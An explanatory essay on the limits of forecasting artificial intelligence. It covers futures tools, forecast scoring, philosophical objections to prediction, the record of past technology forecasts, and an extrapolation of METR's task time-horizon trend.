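# The limits of futures tools for predicting artificial intelligence

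## What futures tools are and what is claimed for them

Futures tools are organised methods for thinking about what may happen. They include trend lines, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, scenario workshops and role-playing games, and people have applied all of them to artificial intelligence (AI). Some produce a probability, while others produce a story or a discussion that the participants would not otherwise have had. Someone with a question about AI needs to know which kind of answer a tool gives before deciding how far to trust it.

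### Forecasts and scenarios

Asked whether AI will replace computer programmers, a forecaster might say there is a 20% chance that US employers will have fewer than half as many programmers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025, according to official employment statistics. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, by when and with what probability, that someone can later check. In this example, the official statistics are part of the resolution criteria, the written rule a third party uses to decide whether the event has happened. Without that rule, two people could look at the same labour market in 2031 and both claim to have been right.

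A scenario writer would answer the same question with a scenario, which is a coherent description of one possible future that the writer does not claim is the likely one. For example, companies in 2030 might still employ most of their programmers, but the programmers spend their days reviewing code written by AI systems, and firms have stopped hiring graduates. A fault in one widely used component then halts payments in several countries, and banks find that few people know how to repair it. This scenario is a poor guide to the number of programmers in 2030, but it could lead a bank to ask who would repair its software, which the figure of 20% would not.

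In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, class scenarios as conditional predictions: if certain conditions hold, certain outcomes follow. One of their examples is Robin Hanson's argument that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Such a claim can be tested only once the condition holds. Authors can also include dates and figures in a scenario and check them later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* checks a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress and finds, for instance, that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Readers may mistake the whole story for a forecast, and Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* criticises policymakers for using fictional scenarios about AI in this way.

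### How to score a forecast

A single event can rarely show that a probability was wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen. Over many events, a reader can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The other common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

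Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five of the ten happen.

- Ana gives every event 50%. Half of them happen, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.25.
- Ben gives five events 80%, and four of those happen. He gives the other five 20%, and one of those happens. He is perfectly calibrated too, and his average score is 0.16.
- Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. She is right eight times at no cost and wrong twice at a cost of 1 each, for an average of 0.20.

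Ana's forecasts are well calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Ben's do, because he also distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, which statisticians call resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria). Carla knows as much as Ben but scores worse because she is overconfident. The Brier score combines calibration and resolution, so a low score alone does not establish good calibration. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) accordingly asks AI forecasters for both.

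### Avin's survey

Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote a survey of these tools in 2018. It came out as a paper in January 2019, and an anthology on global risk reprinted it in September 2024. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) starts with fiction, the best-known source of ideas about AI's future, and goes on to books by experts from one discipline. It then covers group methods (expert surveys, public polls, interdisciplinary studies, and the syntheses of evidence that governments and academies commission), followed by the extrapolation of data trends. It ends with methods in which the audience takes part, such as workshops, video games and role-play.

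The table below condenses his own summary. The last column describes the supply of each tool when he wrote.

| Tool | What it offers | Where it falls short | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination, fairly open to anyone | Little realism or accountability; a pull to extremes; a few hits dominate | Too much |
| Single-discipline studies | Depth of fact and argument | Weak prediction; experts' disputes can paralyse readers; hard to combine across fields | Growing fast |
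| Surveys | A snapshot of current beliefs; pooling offsets some biases | Weak prediction; questions are hard to write and easy to misread | A few key studies |
| Interdisciplinary studies | A rounded view and direct contact with policymakers | Groupthink and caution; scope easily too narrow or too broad | Few, growing fast |
| Evidence synthesis | A broad picture built for policy use | Slow, laborious, soon out of date | Few |
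| Trend extrapolation | Measurements that few people dispute | Trends bend or break; measures need constant renewal | A few centres, scattered data |
| Participatory workshops | Experts and public explore together; legitimacy for policy | Costly; participants are hard to recruit and need teaching | None on long-term AI |
| Interactive fiction | Players try out many alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus tight limits of budget and skill | Several, few realistic |
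| Role-play | Stakeholders explore a future jointly | Gaps in knowledge stall play; much depends on the experts and the facilitator | Few |

Avin warns that expert surveys show what people think but not why, and that all the respondents could be wrong in the same way. He would treat a survey as data about current beliefs, which may themselves shape what happens. He expects trend data to bring people up to date on what AI can already do, even where the trend is a poor guide to the future. Government consultations, in his view, tend to avoid the most uncertain and disputed matters, which may be the ones that most need attention.

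He ranks no tool above all the others and calls for a more balanced mix of tools. He thought realistic role-play that draws on data and the other methods had been neglected, and his survey led to one such game, Intelligence Rising.

Three claims run through the survey:

1. No tool reliably predicts the future of AI.
2. Tools can widen the range of futures that people consider, and so reduce surprises.
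3. Tools can create common languages and models, with which people can talk constructively about the futures they want or want to avoid.

The abstract of the original paper, *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), attributes the second and third benefits only to "several tools". The summary at the start of Avin's reprinted chapter is less specific and could be read as a claim about all the tools. The original wording is easier to defend because his table describes some tools that narrow people's thinking.

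### What the claims rest on

Avin ran no tests. He calls the survey illustrative and says his examples lean strongly towards the regions, languages and disciplines he knows. The survey draws mainly on work in the humanities and has no entry for forecasting tournaments or prediction markets, where much of the scoring of forecasts has taken place.

He relies on other people's research for the first claim, and takes his figures on AI mainly from Armstrong and Sotala. In a database of 257 predictions about AI, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. Experts often disagreed by fifty years, so many of them had to be far off. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that nothing distinguished the experts from anyone else.

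That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who quoted experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by type of person. He found that 54% of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most cognitive work at human level) fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, so Grace's correction mostly removes the original finding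 and provides little to replace it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still quotes the original finding without the correction.

Avin's claim still holds, because it requires only that experts predicted badly, and the fifty-year gaps remain. But the database is narrower evidence than it looks, because it covers only one question, the arrival of human-level AI. Such AI had not arrived by 2012, so any prediction that it would arrive by a given year had either failed or was still open.

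Avin cites Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) for the limits of trend extrapolation, but the paper is more encouraging than his use of it suggests. It tests forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, each made using only the data that would have been available at the time. Its model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts grow less certain the further ahead they reach, and Farmer and Lafond pooled many technologies to estimate how fast. They could then estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Trends in their data sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. However, they studied only unit costs, not capabilities such as an AI system's ability to do a job.

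Avin backs the second claim with examples and reasoning. Fiction explores worlds that no committee would propose, and a strategy game lets a player try many combinations of technology and diplomacy. But his survey also says that popular stories can fix attention on extreme or implausible futures and crowd out better ones, and that the need to entertain and the habit of giving AI a robot body make this worse. One could measure whether a tool widens or narrows someone's thinking by comparing the futures they take seriously before and after using it, but Avin reports no such measurement.

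The third claim has the least support. It fits Avin's account of workshops and role-plays, which bring together developers, officials and members of the public who otherwise hear different stories about AI. His closest practical examples are stakeholder workshops on self-driving cars. He gives no example of a term or model that rival camps in AI adopted because a futures tool had supplied it.

### What "reliably" should mean

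There is a serious case against the first claim. Farmer and Lafond found that some technologies have followed steady trends for decades. Some measures of AI have also risen steadily. Forecasters have also begun to publish numbers that others can check, which few did for AI when Avin wrote. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress over the coming year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. On one benchmark, respondents expected a score of 88%, and the AI Futures Project gives the actual score as 81%.

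The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, provides a longer record. It grades its own predictions, and of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* covers predictions about AI more generally and is less critical than Avin. It judges them less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, but still potentially fairly informative.

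Whether such results refute Avin depends on what he means by "reliably", which he does not define. A workable standard is that a tool is reliable for a question if its past forecasts on questions of the same kind and time span were calibrated and did better than a simple baseline.

The test includes a baseline because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as Ana was. The baseline might be the historical frequency of similar events, the assumption that nothing will change, or a straight line through the past data. The State of AI Report's record cannot meet this test, even if one accepts the report's own grading. Calibration cannot be measured from hits and misses without probabilities, and a hit rate of 48% would be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones. The 2025 survey comes closer, but it covers a single year and few questions, most of which depend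 on the same underlying progress. Its forecasts would also need to be compared with a straight line through the earlier benchmark scores.

The kind of question and its time span matter because forecasting skill may not carry over from one to another. A forecaster can do well at predicting whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test within a year or two, but badly at predicting when AI will match human general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this point and adds that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet resolved. No tool can therefore meet the standard on that question, and Avin's first claim holds there because no track record exists. A record has begun to form for forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead, so a tool could come to meet the standard for those while remaining untested on questions decades away.

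## Deciding whether a question about AI can be forecast

For most questions about AI, no forecaster has a track record yet, so the reader has to judge from the question itself whether a forecast is worth having. Each of five arguments against predicting AI's future identifies a weakness that only some questions have, but none of them shows that prediction is impossible in general.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

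The philosopher Karl Popper claimed in 1957 that he had refuted, on purely logical grounds, the idea that anyone can predict the course of history. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument from the preface to Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
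2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Progress in AI seems especially hard to forecast because it is largely the growth of knowledge. For example, today's language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Anyone who could have described it in detail in 2010 would have invented it then.

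Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, since we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, nobody has any of it now, but the definition leaves open how much of it can be predicted. The article also mentions a more familiar reply, that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build one.

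For AI, the television reply is the more useful of the two. A forecaster can predict that some new method will raise a test score without knowing what the method is. The steady cost trends in Farmer and Lafond's data support this, since nobody could have listed the inventions behind them in advance. Popper conceded part of this. According to naimisha_forest, he accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and claimed to rule out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge influences events.

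Popper's point about trends is harder to answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought astronomers could predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which isn't true of human society. A trend in society lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Popper didn't deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful, but he thought a trend had to be explained before anyone could base a prediction on it. A forecaster can respond as Farmer and Lafond did, by using the errors in forecasts of similar trends to set the width of the new forecast, but this works only if the new trend resembles the old ones.

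### Probabilities for one-off events

The economist Frank Knight raised a different problem in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out a probability, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from the frequency in a large group of similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and can treat the loss as a running cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group, and the arrival of AGI seems to be one of them. If a probability has to rest on a frequency, then "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030" expresses only how the forecaster feels.

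The best reply is that people can score a forecaster's probabilities for one-off events if the forecaster makes enough forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether particular presidents would still be in office on a given date, and whether particular countries' borders would change. These events had little in common, but Tetlock could still score the forecasts because he had many of them. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that Tetlock had fixed the possible answers in advance, so he could compare the experts' accuracy with random guessing.

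So a probability for AGI can still be meaningful despite Knight's distinction, but the reader has no reason to believe it until someone has scored the same forecaster or method on comparable questions.

Forecasters can start from how often something happened in a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to guide a forecast. With AGI, the forecast can depend on which class they choose. They will find a long run of failures if they count past predictions that human-level AI would arrive by a certain date, but a long run of successes if they count the tests that AI systems once failed and now pass, and neither class is obviously the right one.

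### AI that helps to build AI

AI research consists largely of tasks such as writing code and designing experiments, and AI systems now do part of that work. In February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". If better systems speed up work on their successors, progress could accelerate. The trends that forecasters extend come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so they may be of little use for predicting what follows.

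Suppose an ability must double ten times to reach a certain level, and the first doubling takes a year.

- If every doubling takes a year, the level arrives after 10 years.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because AI is speeding up the research, it arrives after about 6.5 years.
- If each takes 10% more time, because the remaining problems are harder, it arrives after about 16 years.

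After two doublings, the three cases have taken 2, 1.9 and 2.1 years. Measurement error could easily hide differences that small, so a forecaster with good data might still be unable to tell which case applies.

There are some good replies to this. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet the number of transistors on a chip still grew at a fairly steady rate for decades. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, and AI cannot supply these as easily as it can write code. Forecasters can also watch for the change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 report from the think tank RAND, urges AI companies to track how much of their research AI carries out. It suggests that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

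These replies don't settle whether progress will accelerate, but they limit how much that possibility undermines forecasting. In the example, the uncertainty is trivial after two years and enormous after ten. Feedback of this kind therefore gives strong reason to distrust narrow forecasts of the distant future, but little reason to distrust forecasts for the next year.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

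A forecast about AI, unlike one about a comet, can change the event it predicts, because people read it and act on it. This effect is called reflexivity. If investors believe that AGI is close, they may fund the companies trying to build it and bring it closer. If a bank hears that criminals will soon use AI to break into its systems, it may secure them, and the warning will then look mistaken. A sceptic could conclude that nobody can forecast such events, because publishing a forecast changes the facts it was based on.

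Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that influenced what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Chip makers came to treat the prediction as a timetable. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of the advances that each new generation of chips would need, and a company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had good reason to do the same.

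It is hard to tell how much Moore's prediction caused its own success, because there is no chip industry unaware of the prediction to compare with. Armstrong and Sotala class Moore's law as a non-causal model, one that extends a trend without explaining it, and ask what has been driving the trend. If shared expectations were the main cause, the trend could end once enough companies stopped believing in it. But expectations alone were clearly not enough. In the early 2000s, chipmakers' roadmaps also included chips with ever higher clock speeds, yet clock speeds levelled off within a few years because the chips ran too hot.

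Forecasters can also allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 40% would make it wrong by cutting the chance to 20%, but a forecast of 27% would be right, because it would cut the chance by about 13 points, to 27%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that as long as people's reactions vary smoothly with the published forecast, there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it.

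In practice, nobody knows to within half a point how people will react to a forecast. How much this matters depends on who hears it. It matters for a famous forecast of AGI, which can influence a lot of investment and perhaps some laws, but not for a private guess about a test score.

### Experts who never find out

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint paper about when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had spent his career admiring the judgement of firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had documented experts' mistakes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasters do not, and they warned that an expert's confidence is a poor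 guide to whether the conditions hold.

AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can practise predicting it. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research on expert performance to argue that experts should not be expected to predict the timing of human-level AI well. That seems right for intuitive predictions, because AI researchers have had years of feedback on their guesses about which experiments will work but none on their guesses about when AGI will arrive.

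The argument doesn't apply in the same way to a forecast derived from data and stated assumptions, because other people can check the steps. Forecasters can also practise on shorter questions, but it isn't clear how well that practice carries over to longer ones. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in Tetlock's later tournaments ran for one to six months. In Tetlock's earlier study, published in 2005, accuracy fell towards chance on questions that mostly ran for three to five years, although it fell by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people cite the result. Only a few of the study's ten-year forecasts had come due when it was published.

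### How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

If these arguments were decisive, attempts to forecast technology decades ahead should have failed almost completely. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge these forecasts.

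Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Albright scored the forecasts. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant that the innovation might still happen. Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if it scored 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that threshold. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

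The total combines fields with very different accuracy. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but less than about 50% were correct in every other field. He thinks this is because the falling cost and rising power of the underlying technology were already visible in 1967.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a more favorable overall figure. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, and at least four assessed each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had built the system and qualified it through tests, or if anyone was selling it or using it, even experimentally. Assessors could also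 give partial credit.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensing and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hit rates depend heavily on the rules for counting a hit, so 45% and 76% don't measure the same thing. The futurist Andy Hines graded Kahn and Wiener's list and found that 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close, so a generous judge could have reported 74%. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. But Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span. A technology forecast for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26, while Kott and Perconti would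 have counted it even if it had arrived in year 2.

Three other problems limit what the high scores can prove.

- Neither study has a baseline. Some of the military systems may have been well into development when the authors wrote about them, and an ordinary engineer might have done as well.
- Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that appeared without anyone on their list having forecast them. They call this perhaps their most serious limitation. A military planner, or anyone worried about surprises from AI, would care about those misses at least as much as the hits.
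- The forecasters gave few usable probabilities. Where Kahn and Wiener did indicate their confidence, it was far too high. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true.

The studies are still good evidence against the strongest reading of Popper, because people named many technologies decades ahead without knowing the discoveries that would make them possible. But nothing in the studies suggests that those people could have given reliable probabilities or dates for the technologies.

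Both studies also found that forecasts about information technology did better, but this may not carry over to AI. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) reviewed the Hudson Institute's work and argued that anyone in 1966 who extended the past pace of change would have predicted far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. All of these fields had advanced impressively by 1966, so a forecaster needed some reason to think that one trend would last and the others would slow down. Business computing mainly needed cheaper and better versions of existing machines, and it is disputed whether the same is true of AGI.

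### Which stage a forecast is about

Some forecasts of AI seem to contradict each other when they don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three stages that people often run together:

- A capability exists. Some AI system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- The capability is in use. Companies and other organisations have built it into widely used products or ways of working.
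- Society changes. The effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries are large enough to measure.

The report's example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045. Both could be right, because the researcher is talking about the first stage and the economist about the third.

The gap between stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable system might also help organisations adopt it. However, people may not want what a technology offers. Kay observed in 1998 that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that shoppers weren't interested.

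The later stages also seem harder to predict. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those decades with what happened, and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 applies mostly to the first stage, because they deliberately did not require armies to have widely adopted a system. It therefore doesn't show how well people predict the effects of AI on society.

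Separating the stages can show where two people disagree. Suppose both give a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most programming work by 2030. If that happens, one sees a 30% chance that programming jobs will have halved by 2035, and the other sees an 80% chance. Assuming jobs would not halve without the capability, their overall forecasts for halving are 18% and 48%. The forecasts differ because the two disagree about how quickly employers will respond, so arguing about AI's abilities would not resolve the difference. People also disagree about a single stage while using the same definition, and separating the stages will not remove that disagreement.

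### Five checks

The arguments and the historical record suggest five questions to ask before trusting a forecast. None of the sources above proposes them as a set.

1. Could a stranger resolve the question? Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. Anyone can check the first, but people could argue forever about the second. The information also has to be available when the date comes, and over long periods agencies may stop collecting it.
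2. Is there a data series or a reference class? This is Knight's problem in a practical form. A forecaster with neither has nothing to start from except opinion, and the reader has no simple baseline to compare the forecast with.
3. Will the process that produced the data last until the date? A forecaster should be able to say what has driven a trend and what would stop it. Popper's point about trends and Kay's about the 1960s both belong here.
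4. Do forecasters get feedback on similar questions at that range? Feedback on six-month questions is only weak evidence of skill at fifteen-year ones.
5. Does the forecast, or AI itself, alter the outcome? Either can break the link between past and future, and the effect of AI on its own development grows with the time span.

These checks should not be added up into a score. If a question fails the first check, there is no forecast to evaluate until someone rewrites the question. Failing one of the others is a reason to give a wider range of answers and to trust any single number less. Failing both the second and the fourth is particularly bad, because then neither past events nor the forecaster's record can support the probability.

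Passing all five doesn't mean that the answer will be certain. A coin toss passes easily, and the right forecast is still 50%.

### The checks applied to four questions

| Check | Largest training run by the end of 2027 | Score on a named benchmark in six months | Year AGI arrives | How AI will change government by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a stranger resolve it? | Yes, with an agreed source of estimates | Yes, with agreed test conditions | Not without a definition and a test | No |
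| Data series or reference class? | Yes | Usually | Only loosely related ones | For some parts |
| Will the process last? | Probably | Probably, until scores near the maximum | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Feedback at that range? | Some | Yes | None | Very little |
| Is the outcome altered? | Somewhat | A little | Potentially a lot | A lot |

A forecaster can estimate the size of the largest future AI training run by extending past growth. A training run is the process of producing an AI model from data, and its size is the number of calculations it uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these figures, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Anyone extending that trend now should look for a newer estimate.

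The time horizon is short, and a company planning an enormous training run for 2027 has to secure chips and electricity well beforehand, so forecasters can check for physical signs. The main difficulty is resolving the question, since companies often keep the figures secret. A good version of the question should specify whose estimate counts, on what date, and whether later rounds of training on the same model count towards its total. Companies might also hold back a run, or keep one just below a size that triggers regulation. A forecast on this question deserves moderate trust, and its range should be wide enough to cover a cancelled project.

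**The benchmark score** is the easiest of the four. The question should name the version of the test, who will run it, and what tools and spending the AI system is allowed. Forecasters then find out within months how they did and can try again. They can also compare their forecasts with a simple baseline.

The trend can still mislead. Scores cannot rise above 100%, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, so a score may rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure. This matters mainly to people who want to forecast what AI can do, rather than just its score.

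**The year AGI arrives.** This question fails the first check because AGI has no single definition. The RAND report lists eight definitions of AGI or closely related thresholds, some based on jobs, others on mental abilities or economic effects. Choosing one and attaching a test to it would fix this problem but not the others. No forecaster has had feedback on the arrival of AGI, the available reference classes support different estimates, and over a decade or more the effect of AI on AI research could outweigh everything in the past data.

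Some answers are still better than others. A 99% chance of AGI next year is a much stronger claim than the evidence allows, and so is no chance this century. But any particular median year summarizes a forecaster's assumptions, so it is useful to ask which of them would change it most. Forecasting an earlier milestone, such as AI completing a specified kind of research project by a specified date, would at least provide some feedback sooner.

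A "how" question, such as how AI will affect government in 2040, has no fixed set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. However, it can be used to generate questions that can be forecast, such as whether a named country's benefits agency will decide more than half of new claims without a human decision-maker in 2040, according to its annual report. A stranger could resolve that question, and the agency's earlier adoption of computers would offer a rough reference class.

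Even a perfect answer would cover only a small part of what the person asking probably wanted to know. AI could also change which decisions governments make, who can influence those decisions and whether citizens accept the results, all of which belong to the third of RAND's stages. Governments will heavily influence these changes, so an official who asks how AI will change government by 2040 is partly asking what governments should choose. A set of contrasting scenarios is likely to be more useful for that question than a probability.

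## Extending a measured trend in AI

Two of the four questions in the table above, on training runs and benchmark scores, come with a data series that a forecaster can extend. Doing so takes five steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as a test score or the amount of computation used in training.
2. Choose a window, which is the stretch of past data to use.
3. Fit a curve to the data in that window.
4. Extend the curve to the date in question.
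5. State the error, meaning how far off the answer could be and why.

Many measures of AI have grown exponentially: they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double, and it gives any later value:

value = start × 2^(days / doubling time)

A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every 200 days reaches 200 after 200 days, 400 after 400 days and 800 after 600 days. This growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor.

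### Measuring AI by the length of a task

Benchmark scores are poor data for long-term trends, because AI systems soon reach the top of a test and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech recognition scores, who might have estimated the scores for 2015 but couldn't have used the chart to predict the progress in reading comprehension after 2016.

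METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long skilled people take to do them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

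chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

The chance of success is 50% when the task length equals h, so h is the time horizon. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve that METR (2026) fitted in March gives a 50% chance of success at about 12 hours but an 80% chance at little more than one hour, so a headline time horizon depends on which success rate it uses.

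The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. METR (2026) has tried to correct that misreading. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the task, and an employee who already knew the code could be much quicker.

### One starting point, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The longest horizon listed was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic on 24 November 2025. METR gave doubling times for three windows. The doubling time for the longest window was 196.5 days. At that rate, the horizon would double 365 / 196.5 = 1.86 times in a year, which would multiply it by 3.6, to about 19 hours. The same calculation for the other windows gives very different answers.

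| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 254 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 37 hours | about 1,770 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 93 hours | about 28,000 hours |

After three years, the slowest trend gives about six working weeks and the fastest about 14 working years. These results differ 110-fold, although both trends start from the same model and use the same formula.

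The long window is less easily swayed by a few unusual models, although METR had to reuse estimates from its older task set for the years before 2023. The short window is better if the process behind the trend has changed, as it probably has. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which they train partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. But its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. If that explanation is right, it supports using the short window to forecast next year but not 2029.

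The short window also contains less data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a fourfold range. An error in the starting value multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, while an error in the doubling time compounds. After about 11 months, the gap between the slowest and fastest trends is wider than the whole interval around the starting value. Better measurement of today's models would therefore help most with a forecast of a few months, but a forecaster looking several years ahead should concentrate on the doubling time and show results for more than one window.

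### How the forecasts fared

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes a calculation much like the one in the top row of the table. Growth from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her own software engineering forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. The slowest trend predicted about 7 hours for that date, and the fastest about 9. However, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

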